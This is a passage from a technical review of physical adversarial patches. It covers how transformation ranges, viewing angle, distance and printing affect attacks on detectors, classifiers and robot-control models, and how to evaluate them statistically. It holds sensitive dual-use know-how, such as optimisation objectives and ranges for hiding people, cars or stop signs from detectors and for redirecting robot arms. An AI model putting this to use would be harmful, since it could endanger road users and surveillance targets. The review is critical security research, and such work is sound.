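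Thys and colleagues chose their weights by trial and error, and the values do not carry over to other patches because both penalties are sums over all the texels. Storing the same design with twice as many texels on each side roughly quadruples the NPS and doubles the total variation, but leaves the objectness score unchanged. In *TRAP*, raising the TV weight from 0.5 to 1 reduced the share of fine detail in the patch only from 0.283 to 0.253, but a weight of 10 reduced it to 0.016 and a weight of 100 to 0.004. The paper says that the smoother patches still worked but gives no success rate for each weight, so the effect of smoothing on the success rate remains unknown.

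During optimisation, Thys and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way and randomly changed its size, brightness, contrast and noise. They compared three attack losses against the detector YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians, with a patch of random noise as the control. The table gives recall, the share of people that the detector still found.

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
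| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Minimises the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Minimises the product of objectness and "person" score | 39.31% |
| Minimises objectness | 26.46% |

The 100% figure is guaranteed, because the same detector supplied the correct answers. Minimising the "person" score alone tended to change the label but leave the box in place. One patch that minimised the product ended up looking like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

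All these results are digital, and the test applied the same random transformations as the optimisation. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a print and judged that it worked quite well, but they gave no success rate.

### Choosing the range

EOT prepares a patch only for the conditions in T, so the attacker must choose how much each one varies. Published choices differ widely. The table includes the ranges listed as widely used in a survey by Wang and colleagues, and those from two recent studies, *The Outline of Deception* (2025), on traffic signs, and *Vision Transformers* (2025), on a newer family of image models. The last column converts size into distance, assuming the print appears at its normal size from 2 m.

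| Source | Rotation within the picture | Size | Brightness | Equivalent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, flat images | ±22.5° | 0.9 to 1.4 | shifted by up to 0.05 | 1.4 to 2.2 m |
| Wang and colleagues, common values | ±15° | 0.25 to 1.25 | shifted by up to 0.25 | 1.6 to 8 m |
| *The Outline of Deception* | ±15° | 0.9 to 1.1 | multiplied by 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 m |
| *Vision Transformers* | ±20° | 0.25 to 1.25 | shifted by up to 0.1 | 1.6 to 8 m |

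Sizes from 0.9 to 1.1 cover a person who takes half a step towards the camera or away from it. The wider range reaches 8 m, but drawing sizes evenly favours close views. Only a quarter of the draws fall between 4 and 8 m, although that is more than 60% of the distance covered. An attacker who expects a distant camera has to draw distances evenly instead, or weight the draws towards the far end.

Lennon and colleagues provide the best measurements of the effect of range. They made patches for 15 target classes against the classifier ResNet-50 and grouped the classes by how easy they were to induce. For each patch, they varied one condition during optimisation and tested over a much wider range. The table gives success averaged over the whole test range.

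| Condition | Range in optimisation | Easiest five classes | Middle five | Hardest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (rotation within the picture) | None | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| | ±45° | 49% | 35% | 4% |
| | ±90° | 65% | 50% | 2% |
| | ±180° | 81% | 49% | 2% |
| Yaw (turn about the vertical axis) | None | 34% | 26% | 6% |
| | ±20° | 43% | 34% | 9% |
| | ±40° | 48% | 45% | 9% |
| | ±60° | 52% | 47% | 7% |
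| Distance (arbitrary units) | 7 only | 31% | 22% | 4% |
| | 6 to 8 | 53% | 41% | 13% |
| | 5 to 9 | 56% | 52% | 14% |
| | 4 to 10 | 67% | 57% | 20% |

Patches optimised over too narrow a range can fail outside it, as the roll results show most clearly. In the easiest and middle groups, patches optimised without roll succeeded almost every time when upright, but their success rate collapsed at any other angle.

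In the middle group, patches optimised over the full circle succeeded between 40% and 80% of the time at every angle, so they never matched the near-certain success of the upright patch. Extending the range from 90 to 180 degrees either way did not improve the group's average. The easiest classes kept improving as the range widened, so the best range depends partly on the target.

Some of the drop in peak effectiveness may come from too short an optimisation run. Lennon and colleagues optimised every patch on 200 batches of 32 images, however many angles it had to cover, and did not test whether a longer run would have restored the peak.

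Geometry limits how far a patch can be turned in yaw and still work, whatever range of angles it is optimised over. Even patches optimised for yaw up to 60 degrees lost effect sharply near that angle, and almost all failed completely by 70 degrees. The easiest classes averaged 52% on this test, fairly close to the 67% that a patch would average if it always worked within 60 degrees and never beyond.

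Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, had earlier found the same pattern for rotation with 100 target classes. Wider rotation ranges lowered peak success and raised average success. They suggest this happens because a detail that helps at one angle gets in the way at another, and averaging favours details that help moderately at many angles. The two studies share several researchers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

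Fendley and colleagues also found that size mattered more than rotation or position. Success fell sharply once the patch was narrower than about 30% of the image. The 20 cm print seen from 2 m in the worked example takes up only 7% of the picture's width. Patches optimised at large sizes were more likely to work at small sizes than patches optimised at small sizes were to work at large ones. Position mattered little, as long as the optimisation had varied it.

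All of these experiments were digital. The clearest sign that too much variation also harms printed patches comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that stronger random colour and noise changes made theirs less effective. Athalye and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, no pattern can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

### Effects the distribution leaves out

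Optimising a patch over a wide range of angles doesn't prepare it for other kinds of change, such as a shift in position. During optimisation, Thys and colleagues always placed their patch at the centre of the person. The printed patch tended to fail when people held it elsewhere, and Thys and colleagues attribute this to the fixed position.

Partly covering a patch can weaken the attack more. *TRAP* simulated objects lying on patches made to redirect three robot-control models. With 10% of the patch covered at its edge, the attack succeeded in 44.4%, 62.9% and 8.6% of trials on the three models. With the same area covered at the centre, it succeeded in only 2.8%, 20.0% and 0%. The paper suggests adding random covering to the optimisation but does not test this.

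Robots raise a further difficulty, because the patch changes what the camera sees next. Attackers usually collect views by recording the robot as it performs a task without the patch. Once the patch alters the robot's movements, the arm and camera can reach positions that are missing from the recordings. Ye and colleagues show this in one scene, where three perturbations optimised on recorded views matched the desired actions more closely than their own method did, but failed when the robot acted on them. Their method runs the robot with the current patch after each round of updates and optimises on the views it reaches. Random rotation and brightness could not supply those views, because they differ in the scene around the patch.

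### Which transformations matter on paper?

The direct way to measure how much each transformation matters would be to remove one at a time, optimise a new patch without it, then print that patch and photograph it beside one optimised with all of them. Hardly anyone has published such a test, and the closest recent studies each omit part of it.

Woo and Lee compare patches optimised with and without simulated weather, and a random control, both on screen and in print. This isolates the effect of weather, but both optimised versions include geometric and colour changes, so the comparison does not separate their effects. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) test versions without the perspective warp, without the TV penalty and without either. They score these versions digitally, on 358 photographs with the pattern pasted in, and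 print only the complete version. Wei and colleagues (2024) and Cheng and colleagues (2024) used printed comparisons to test models of the camera, but did not separate the effects of rotation, size, brightness and noise.

The amount of work that physical tests require explains part of the gap. A test of five transformations needs the complete patch, five reduced versions and a control. With three optimisation runs for each optimised version, and 20 photographs of each print at each of ten combinations of distance and angle, that comes to 19 prints and 3,800 photographs. Bagley and colleagues give three reasons why researchers so often evaluate patches digitally: physical tests take time, they are expensive, and it is difficult to hold every other condition steady.

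The shortage matters because researchers disagree about how much EOT has solved. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call EOT combined with differentiable rendering a "relatively mature" answer to changes of view and light, and consider transfer to unknown models the harder problem. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that such techniques improve how patches are made but do not establish how well one fixed patch works as the camera moves through a real scene. The second position is better supported because, without printed ablations, a complete method's success does not show that its random transformations were responsible.

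### Known cameras and real photographs

An attacker who knows the camera can use a measured homography and colour mapping instead of much of the guesswork. Optimising for views that will never occur then no longer reduces the patch's success, but the patch may fail if anything moves.

In *CAAP* (2026), a study of palmprint recognition, researchers printed their patches and photographed ten people under conditions as close as possible to those of the original data, which can inflate the results. They took 20 pictures of each person for each type of attack, and counted a targeted attack as successful if the system reported the chosen identity in at least one of the 20. If each picture had an independent 5% chance of success, 64% of people would still count as successes. The measure suits an attacker who can try 20 times, but it cannot be compared with a success rate per photograph.

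Real photographs can also provide varied views. Kalidasu and Ganapathy took 300 pictures of one car by day, in the evening and at night, and used 240 of them for optimisation. They marked the corners of the number plate in each picture, which took less than three seconds, and used them to compute a homography for pasting a printed border around the plate. The border was therefore optimised on angles, distances and backgrounds that a camera had recorded. In the best conditions they tested, it reduced the accuracy of an open-source plate reader by 60% and produced the attacker's chosen number 18% of the time. They did not compare it with a border optimised on randomly sampled views, so it is unclear whether using real photographs helped.

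A photograph captures the real light on the scene but not on the patch, which the program pastes in afterwards. Kalidasu and Ganapathy varied only how dark the border was, so a yellow street lamp would tint the car in the picture but not the border. Photographs also limit the attacker to the views somebody collected. Athalye and colleagues raise this objection to the road-sign study of Eykholt and colleagues, which optimised over photographs of real signs. Taking and preparing enough pictures may be expensive, and for a solid object there is no simple rule for mapping a surface pattern into each photograph.

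An attacker can also combine measurement with EOT, as *TRAP* does. The measurements can set the centre of the distribution, and their likely errors can set its width. In the earlier example, a camera mount that sags by one degree moves the patch by 8 pixels in the model's input. Random shifts of about that size would prepare the patch for the sag without optimising it for positions the camera will never show.

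## How does success change with angle and distance?

Even a patch optimised over many views works better from some positions than from others. In most published tests, success is highest when the camera faces the patch and drops as the patch turns away or appears smaller in the picture. This drop is hard to measure because models also recognise distant or turned objects less often when no patch is present.

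### The first tests with distance

By mid-2017, most evidence for physical attacks came from photographs taken close up. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that such attacks would matter little to a self-driving car, which sees a sign from many distances as it approaches. They altered photographs of stop signs with three methods: the single-step and iterative attacks from the 2016 printing experiment, and L-BFGS, which searches for a small change that fools the model. These methods altered the whole sign instead of adding a patch, and used only one view of each sign.

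The team altered 100 signs to defeat the detector YOLO and 30 to defeat a traffic-sign classifier. They printed them on A4 paper with unaltered copies and photographed everything from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, which for signs that small corresponds to a few metres from a real one. They reported destruction rates, and their percentages match whole-number counts among the signs recognised in the unaltered print. Subtracting each rate from 100% therefore gives the ASR:

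| Attack | Model used to compute it | ASR at 0.5 m | ASR at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | Detector | 22% | 18% |
| Iterative | Detector | 68% | 14% |
| L-BFGS | Detector | 49% | 7% |
| Single-step | Classifier | 30% | 78% |
| Iterative | Classifier | 40% | 33% |
| L-BFGS | Classifier | 10% | 0% |

Five of the six attacks weakened with distance. The exception had a coarser pattern, which Lu and colleagues think was easier to pick up from further away. However, its 78% success rate represents only seven signs out of nine.

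The fall in ASR for the other attacks is less clear than it looks. The detector found 65 of the 100 unaltered signs at 0.5 m but only 28 at 1.5 m, while the number of iteratively altered signs it found hardly changed, from 29 to 27. The ASR fell because the longer distance removed most signs from the count, probably leaving those that were easiest to recognise.

For a road test, the team fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely mislabelled the altered signs, and it called one a sports ball in only two frames. In the laboratory, it labelled another altered sign a "toilet" from one angle at about 20 cm but recognised it from every other position.

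Lu and colleagues concluded that a car could ignore such brief errors by taking a majority vote over many frames. This defence would fail against a pattern that succeeds in most frames, so they asked whether anyone could build one that works under "many or most viewing conditions".

### Real photographs combined with simulated changes

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, optimised one pattern over many views of a road sign. Their objective is

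$$\arg\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\,\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p+\text{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

Here δ is the change to the sign, and the mask M_x confines it to chosen areas. The first term keeps the change small, the second penalises unprintable colours, and J is the classifier's loss for the target class y\*. The views X^V include photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. The program also randomly crops the photographs, changes their brightness and transforms their geometry. T_i moves the pattern in the same way as the sign, so it stays attached.

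The photographs include physical effects that a simulation might omit, and the simulated changes add views that nobody photographed. To place the stickers, the team first optimised a pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrates the change in a few areas. They then put sticker-shaped masks over those areas and optimised again.

They attacked two classifiers: LISA-CNN, trained on American signs, and GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs substituted. The laboratory grid had 15 positions:

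| Distance | Angles from face on |
|---|---|
| 5 feet (1.5 m) | 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |
| 10 feet (3 m) | 0°, 15°, 30° |
| 15 and 20 feet (4.6 and 6.1 m) | 0°, 15° |
| 25, 30 and 40 feet (7.6, 9.1 and 12.2 m) | 0° |

For the drive-by test, they mounted a phone on a car and began recording about 250 feet (76 m) from the sign. They drove at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the targeted ASR in both tests.

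| Pattern | Classifier | Chosen wrong class | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Altered arrow on a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | – |
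| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

These rates are much higher than those in the earlier road test, but they show no simple trend with distance or angle. The graffiti-like stickers failed at four of the five positions 5 feet away, including face on, and worked at every position 15 feet or more away. The stickers for GTSRB-CNN worked at 60 degrees from 5 feet but failed at 15 degrees from both 10 and 15 feet. Each position has one result, so some of this could be chance. The grid also doesn't include steep angles at long distances.

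The drive-by rates are averages over frames, so stretches where the car moved slowly count for more. Every test used an unaltered sign as the comparison, so the results do not show how often unoptimised stickers would have caused misclassification.

Eykholt and colleagues also tried stickers on household objects, using the general image classifier Inception v3. It labelled a microwave as a phone at 9 of 10 positions between 2 and 20 feet, and a coffee mug as a cash machine at 10 of 14 positions between 8 and 32 inches. At the other four mug positions, all at 24 inches or more, it gave some other wrong label.

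### Did cropping remove the effect of distance?

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the sticker study. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. They proposed cropping as the explanation, since the sticker study's team had cut each sign out of the picture by hand and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it.

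With the camera from the earlier worked example, a 76 cm stop sign is about 1,450 pixels wide in a photograph from 5 feet and 180 from 40 feet. After cropping and resizing, both are 32 pixels wide, so the laboratory grid changed the classifier's input far less than you would expect from the distances. A detector that shrinks the whole photograph to 640 pixels would instead receive signs about 230 and 29 pixels wide.

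Cropping removes less of the effect of angle. Stretching the crop to a square restores the sign's width but doesn't correct the taper, which makes the sign's near edge appear about 55% taller than its far edge at 5 feet and 60 degrees. The poster still produced the chosen error at that position, as did the black and white stickers with both classifiers. This is good evidence that these patterns tolerated perspective. The drive-by test also included some real loss of detail, since a sign 250 feet away would be only about 29 pixels wide even in a full-resolution photograph.

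Eykholt and colleagues later repeated the test of the black and white stickers with roughly random crops that kept most of the sign in view. The rate of misclassification as the attacker's chosen class fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The rates for any wrong class were 90% and 100%, respectively. Careful cropping therefore helped the attacker get the chosen class, but the stickers usually caused an error without it.

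Detectors add a further difficulty because their boxes rarely fit an object exactly and the pattern can appear at different places within the box. However, the stickers that failed on YOLO and Faster R-CNN had been optimised for classifiers, so the failure showed that they did not transfer but left open whether detectors could resist patterns optimised for detectors. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this and said only that there was not yet any evidence of a successful physical attack on a detector.

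That evidence soon came, partly from the same group. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) made physical objects that fooled detectors, but their method needed large changes. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the sticker method to make a detector miss stop signs at varying distances and angles. *ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled Faster R-CNN with changes that its authors thought a person would probably notice.

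Optimising over many views therefore answered much of the 2017 objection. Athalye and colleagues' 3D-printed turtle, photographed from many sides, supports the same conclusion for a classifier. But none of these tests shows that one flat pattern works from most possible camera positions.

### Measuring success over a range of poses

Lennon and colleagues, whose simulated patches appeared in the previous section, proposed a measure for this purpose, the mean attack success over transformations (mAST):

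$$\text{mAST}_{\phi}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{1}{\beta-\alpha}\int_{\alpha}^{\beta}S_c(\phi)\,d\phi$$

The variable φ is the condition being tested, such as yaw, and ranges from α to β. The patch for target class c has success rate S_c(φ) at φ. The integral averages each patch's success over the range, and the sum averages over C, the set of target classes. The team estimated this average by dividing each range into 60 steps and pasting the patch into 320 images at each step.

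Two patches can have the same average success rate but work at different angles. Over yaw from −90 to 90 degrees, a patch that always works within 30 degrees of face on and never beyond scores 0.33, as does a patch that works a third of the time at every angle. Testing only from −45 to 45 degrees would raise the first patch's score to 0.67 and leave the second's unchanged. Reports of mAST should therefore include the range tested, and preferably the full curve.

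Roll, which rotates the patch within the picture, reduced success the most when the optimisation left it out. Including a full circle of roll recovered most of the lost success for the easiest target classes. Widening the range of yaw, which turns the patch away from the camera, helped much less. Optimisation can therefore mostly compensate for roll, but it can't restore the information lost through yaw. Distance fell between the two, and closer patches did better even within the range used for optimisation.

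The team also simulated yaw and roll together at 441 combinations. Each rotation had nearly the same effect in combination as it did alone. If this also holds for printed patches, an evaluator could measure the two separately instead of photographing every combination. However, the simulation left out lighting changes and scene geometry.

### From one surveillance camera to another

Tarchoun and colleagues used a homography to project a patch on a person from a reference camera's view into other cameras' views, and measured how well it still worked. They made the patch with the 2019 person-hiding method against YOLOv2 and tested it only digitally.

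The first test used Wildtrack, a set of pedestrian videos from seven cameras. In one reference view the patch reduced recall by 94%, and in three other views by 48%, 47% and 84%. With a second reference camera, the reductions were 78% in its own view and 9% and 58% in two other views. Even without a patch, the detector found only 8% to 44% of the people, depending on the camera.

For the second test, the team photographed 18 people from seven angles and two distances. The detector found everyone without a patch, so the ASR is 100% minus the recall:

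| View | Patch optimised on the 90° view | Patch optimised on the 90° and 60° views |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 29% | 35% |
| 30° | 25% | 28% |
| 60° | 8% | 0% |
| 90° (reference) | 61% | 72% |
| 120° | 7% | 4% |
| 150° | 7% | 18% |
| 175° | 17% | 17% |

A turn of 30 degrees removed most of the effect. Adding the 60-degree view to the optimisation did not help at that angle, although the paper recommends including several views. The test used at most 36 pictures per angle and one patch of each kind, which is too little evidence to reject the recommendation.

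The partial recovery at the sides is harder to explain. If 90 degrees is the front view, a flat patch at 5 degrees keeps only 9% of its width, so its pattern should have little influence. The homographies may be part of the reason, because they treat a person's body as flat. The patch may also have hidden some people simply by covering them, which an unoptimised control patch would have revealed.

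A person hidden from one camera may remain visible to another. Tarchoun and colleagues therefore suggest combining the cameras' views, so that an attacker would have to defeat the detector in all of them.

### Changing the pattern as the camera moves

A screen can change its pattern as the camera moves, so no single pattern has to work from every position. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, fixed flat screens to a parked car and filmed it with a phone from 4 m away. They optimised a separate patch against YOLOv2 for each range of angles and switched the patches by hand, whereas an attacker would need a system that tracked the camera.

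Over a 45-degree range behind the car, with one screen on the back and one on the side, the share of frames with no "car" label was:

| Patches used in turn | Minimising objectness | Minimising the "car" score | Minimising their product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 62.4% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 81.0% | 67.6% |
| 3 | 29.4% | 35.4% | 63.7% |
| 4 | 25.1% | 17.4% | 51.9% |

Switching between two patches helped with two of the three losses, but three or four patches worked worse than two. This may be because each patch was optimised on fewer pictures as the number of patches grew.

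From the side of the car, a single fixed patch succeeded in 90% of frames, while a switched pair succeeded in at most 12%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" therefore does not come from switching. A combination of the best patches for each side succeeded in 80% of frames over a 90-degree sweep.

Every frame without a "car" label counts as a success in these figures, including any in which the detector would have missed the car even without the patch. So does a frame in which the detector gave the car a label such as "bus" or "truck", which might make little difference to a driving system. Patches optimised to avoid all three labels succeeded in 72% of frames over the same sweep.

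### Photographs from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests with real cameras support the general pattern but rarely give a complete curve. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 types of patch at distances of 3, 6 and 9 m, angles from −90 to 90 degrees and five light levels. Detectors with defences did worst within about 30 degrees of face on, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. The patches were also less effective in stronger light. The test used 540 frames from an iPhone 16 Pro, or 18 per patch, which is too few to cover every combination of distance, angle and light.

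*The Outline of Deception* reports a white-box attack success rate (ASR) close to 80% for printed patches on traffic signs. Success fell with distance but stayed similar across the angles tested. This differs from the result for people, perhaps because a flat sign and its patch turn together, while a person seen from the side has a different outline.

Bagley and colleagues also varied the angle in their screen tests with cardboard figures, by up to 45 degrees sideways and 20 degrees vertically. They used a black screen and a random pattern as controls. The results only roughly matched their expectation that the patches would work best face on and steadily worse towards both sides, and some patches still worked at the widest angles. Detection scores also fell with distance for figures without an adversarial patch. When real people held the patches, most changes of position or rotation made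 the attack fail.

In their 2026 study of printed borders for number plates, Kalidasu and Ganapathy photographed a car from a grid of known positions with an iPhone 15 and tested vertical angles with a drone. The plate reader failed so often without a border that they reported the fall in correct readings, instead of an ASR, for the border meant to prevent reading. They also calculated the distance correlation between camera position and performance. This statistic is zero only when two quantities are unrelated, but it does not show whether the attack gets stronger or weaker as the camera moves away.

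*AdvScene* notes that most studies still sample a few viewpoints or distances. A patch that works at 3 and 9 m may fail at 6 m, and the erratic curves from the cardboard figures show that linear interpolation between tested points is unreliable.

### Separating the causes of failure

At least five things can change when the camera moves, and most experiments change several at once:

| Cause | What happens | Closest evidence |
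|---|---|---|
| Fewer pixels on the patch | Fine detail disappears | The drive-by test of Eykholt and colleagues, where cropping kept the sign's share of the input steady |
| Foreshortening | The pattern narrows in one direction | The yaw simulation of Lennon and colleagues, where the background stayed the same |
| Smaller share of the model's input | The patch has less influence on the output | Fendley and colleagues' digital tests of patch size |
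| Glare | Reflections hide part of the pattern | None of these experiments |
| Changed view of the target | The object becomes easier or harder to recognise | The black-screen controls of Bagley and colleagues and the car tests of Hoory and colleagues |

Even the closest evidence is incomplete. Turning a simulated patch narrows it but also reduces the number of pixels it covers. Shrinking a pasted patch reduces both its detail and its share of the input.

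The car tests give the clearest sign that the target's appearance matters. With a screen only on the back, switching patches did not prevent failure once the side of the car came into view. Adding a side screen raised success with a fixed patch from 43% to 74%, but it also added patterned area, so the gain doesn't come only from covering the newly visible side. The cardboard figures avoid this problem because they are flat, so turning them narrows both the figure and the patch without revealing a new side.

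Two comparisons could separate more of the causes. A small print turned by 60 degrees covers about as many pixels as the same print seen face on from 1.4 times the distance. If the turned print fails and the more distant one works, the cause is foreshortening rather than the smaller area. Lennon and colleagues varied yaw and distance but did not match them for area. To measure the effect of glare, an evaluator could photograph matt and glossy copies from the same positions under the same lamps, with unoptimised prints on both papers as controls.

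## How often have printed patches worked in physical tests?

Published success rates for printed patches range from zero to nearly 100%. A patch meant to hide people from a detector worked in 95.8% of the photographs that Wei and colleagues took with six cameras. In a 2026 test, a decal on model vehicles failed in all 21 photographs that counted. Patches that redirect robot arms have worked in a third to a half of trials. The studies differ in their targets, viewing conditions and definitions of success, and some rest on very few independent trials.

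### What makes a physical rate believable?

A physical test needs a printed control patch, because even an unoptimised pattern can make the target harder or easier to recognise. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* reports that, in simulated aerial images, a plain grey square on the roof of a box truck made the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 outline the truck more accurately in 96% of cases. Without the square, the model missed much of the truck's plain body, and any object on the roof gave it more evidence of a vehicle.

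In single runs with the study's four detectors, the unoptimised decal caused between a third and nine tenths as many failures as the optimised one. Much of the attack's apparent success therefore came from adding a decal, whether or not it was optimised.

A random-pattern control matters less when the attacker wants one particular wrong result. A random pattern might hide a car, but it is unlikely to make a robot pick up a knife instead of a carrot. In simulated trials on the robot-control model GraspVLA, *TRAP* found that random noise produced the attacker's chosen action 0.32% of the time, compared with 75.84% for the optimised patch.

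The number of independent trials is often much smaller than the number of pictures. Consecutive video frames show almost the same scene, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. A standard correction is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

where n is the total number of frames, m is the number in each clip, and r is the correlation between results within a clip. If r is 0, the frames are independent; if r is 1, every frame in a clip gives the same result. Ten clips of 500 frames with a correlation of 0.5 contain 5,000 frames but about as much information as 20 independent photographs.

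The same problem arises with repeated pictures of one object. Shrestha and colleagues used 2,534 simulated images for evaluation, but the images show only three vehicles. The researchers therefore estimated uncertainty by resampling vehicles instead of images, which gave wide intervals. Similarly, a hundred photographs of one printed patch can give a good estimate of how well that print works, but they show little about how another patch made with the same method would perform.

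A rate also depends on the conditions covered. In simulated views from nearly overhead, the decal's success against SegFormer-B0 fell steeply with altitude:

| Simulated altitude | Vehicles found without the decal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 68 | 69.1% |
| 30 to 40 m | 55 | 18.2% |
| 40 to 50 m | 60 | 6.7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 55 | 3.6% |

This decal would seem dangerous if tested only below 30 m, but nearly harmless if tested only above 50 m. The average over all four bands is about 26%, but it mostly reflects how many pictures came from each band.

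Small tests also need a confidence bound, especially when the patch never works. Suppose each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n trials fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to a chosen level α, usually 0.05:

$$(1-p_{\max})^n = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

When all n tests fail, the upper bound on the success rate is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. This bound is 35% after 7 failures and 13% after 21, and it takes 59 failures to bring it below 5%.

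### A printed decal with no successes

Shrestha and colleagues printed a decal optimised within their printer's measured gamut, fixed it to two die-cast vehicles and photographed them in three kinds of light. They took 24 pairs of pictures, each with one picture with the decal and one without. Both pictures in a pair were taken from the same camera position, seconds apart, so the light and exposure hardly changed. They had white-box access to the target detector, RetinaNet.

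They had intended to work out the camera's position from a printed frame of markers, but they had reassembled the frame incorrectly. Instead, they rearranged the pinhole equation:

$$d = \frac{f\,L}{L_{px}}$$

Here f is the focal length in pixels, L is the known length of the model vehicle, and L_px is its length in the photograph. They then scaled the distance d up to the altitude at which a full-sized vehicle would appear the same size, which gave altitudes from 11.6 to 49.0 m.

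Of the 24 pairs, 21 fell within the altitude range of the simulation. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 pictures without the decal and in all 21 with it. The upper bound on the success rate is therefore

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} = 1 - 0.867 = 0.133$$

The simulated success rate from nearly overhead was 0.121, which is below this bound. If the decal worked equally well in print, 21 failures in a row would occur 6.7% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that printing weakened the attack. Three more independent failures would have lowered the bound to 0.117 and excluded the simulated rate.

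But the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If changing the light at one position adds no new information, the effective sample size is 7 and the bound rises to 0.348. With a true rate of 12.1%, seven failures in a row would happen 41% of the time. The effective sample size is probably between 7 and 21, so the published bound of 0.133 is too low.

The decal lowered the detector's confidence by an average of 0.024 across the seven positions, but most of that fall came from one position, where the average fall was 0.150. At the other six, the average change ranged from a rise of 0.0002 to a fall of 0.0113, with a mean fall of only 0.003. The 95% interval, calculated over all seven positions, was 0.001 to 0.067, which excludes zero and so seems to indicate a small effect. However, Shrestha and colleagues treat the unusual position as an anomaly rather than evidence that the decal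 works.

The three pairs outside the altitude range were the closest views of one vehicle. RetinaNet found that vehicle in two of the three pictures without the decal. In one of those two cases the decal worked, lowering the score from 0.570 to 0.356. Counting these pairs gives one success in 23 trials, or 4.3%, with an upper bound of about 19% if the trials are independent. The paper states that it leaves them out because of their altitude, but a reader who sees only "no successes" would miss the session's one success, which occurred close up, where the simulation predicts that the decal works best.

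A result of zero successes doesn't need a control patch, because there is nothing to explain, but a future positive result would need one. Averaged over all the simulated views, RetinaNet failed 5.1% of the time with the optimised decal and 3.4% with the unoptimised one. Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability would take about 2,200 independent photographs of each decal. Few physical tests approach that size, so for this detector it would be easier to test a bigger or stronger decal than to collect more photographs.

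An attack can also fail because the patch was poorly optimised. In a separate digital test, a patch computed against the segmentation model UPerNet-Swin-T worked on only 0.5% of vehicles, compared with 0.3% for the control. After Shrestha and colleagues changed the loss and how the program represented the patch's colours, the rate rose to 5.9%. A physical test can fail for the same reason, so one failed print does not prove that a model resists patches.

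### Patches on a car roof and around the car

Woo and Lee (2026) compared patches in three positions against YOLOv3, a detector they had fine-tuned on aerial images of cars. The roof patch covers much of the roof and is printed at A0 size (1,189 by 841 mm). The surrounding patch is three strips on the ground, each 3.2 m by 20 cm, along three sides of the car. The third version keeps only the left and right strips.

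For the digital tests, they measured how much the patch lowered the detector's objectness score for each car:

$$\text{reduction} = \frac{s - \hat{s}}{s}$$

where s is the score without the patch and ŝ is the score with it. They averaged this over all the cars that the detector had found. They also calculated mean average precision (mAP), which is the AP measure from earlier averaged over the object classes. Without a patch, mAP was 56.22%. A larger objectness reduction or a lower mAP means a stronger attack:

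| Position | Optimisation | Objectness reduction | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | Without weather | 72.59% | 5.98% |
| Roof | With weather | 53.76% | 4.10% |
| Roof | Random control | 29.06% | 20.01% |
| Around the car | Without weather | 85.51% | 7.46% |
| Around the car | With weather | 79.37% | 4.93% |
| Around the car | Random control | 20.65% | 27.28% |
| Left and right only | Without weather | 67.43% | 10.85% |
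| Left and right only | With weather | 66.46% | 5.54% |
| Left and right only | Random control | 15.66% | 39.65% |

The strips around the car lowered objectness the most, even though they left the car uncovered. Woo and Lee suggest the strips work by changing the context the detector relies on, such as road texture and shadows.

The controls suggest that adding an object accounts for more of the damage than the paper concludes. A random roof patch lowered mAP by 36 percentage points, about 72% of the 50-point drop caused by the patch optimised without weather. For the strips around the car, the random version caused 59% of the optimised version's drop. The controls had a much weaker effect on objectness, so the paper's claim that the optimised pattern causes most of the damage holds for objectness but not for mAP on these two patches.

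### Did simulated weather help?

The two measures also disagree about weather. During optimisation, the program could brighten or darken the picture, add snow, rain or fog, give the scene autumn colours, or leave it unchanged. This made the patches weaker in all three positions when judged by objectness, but stronger in all three when judged by mAP. When Woo and Lee also added weather to the test pictures, the two measures disagreed in the same way:

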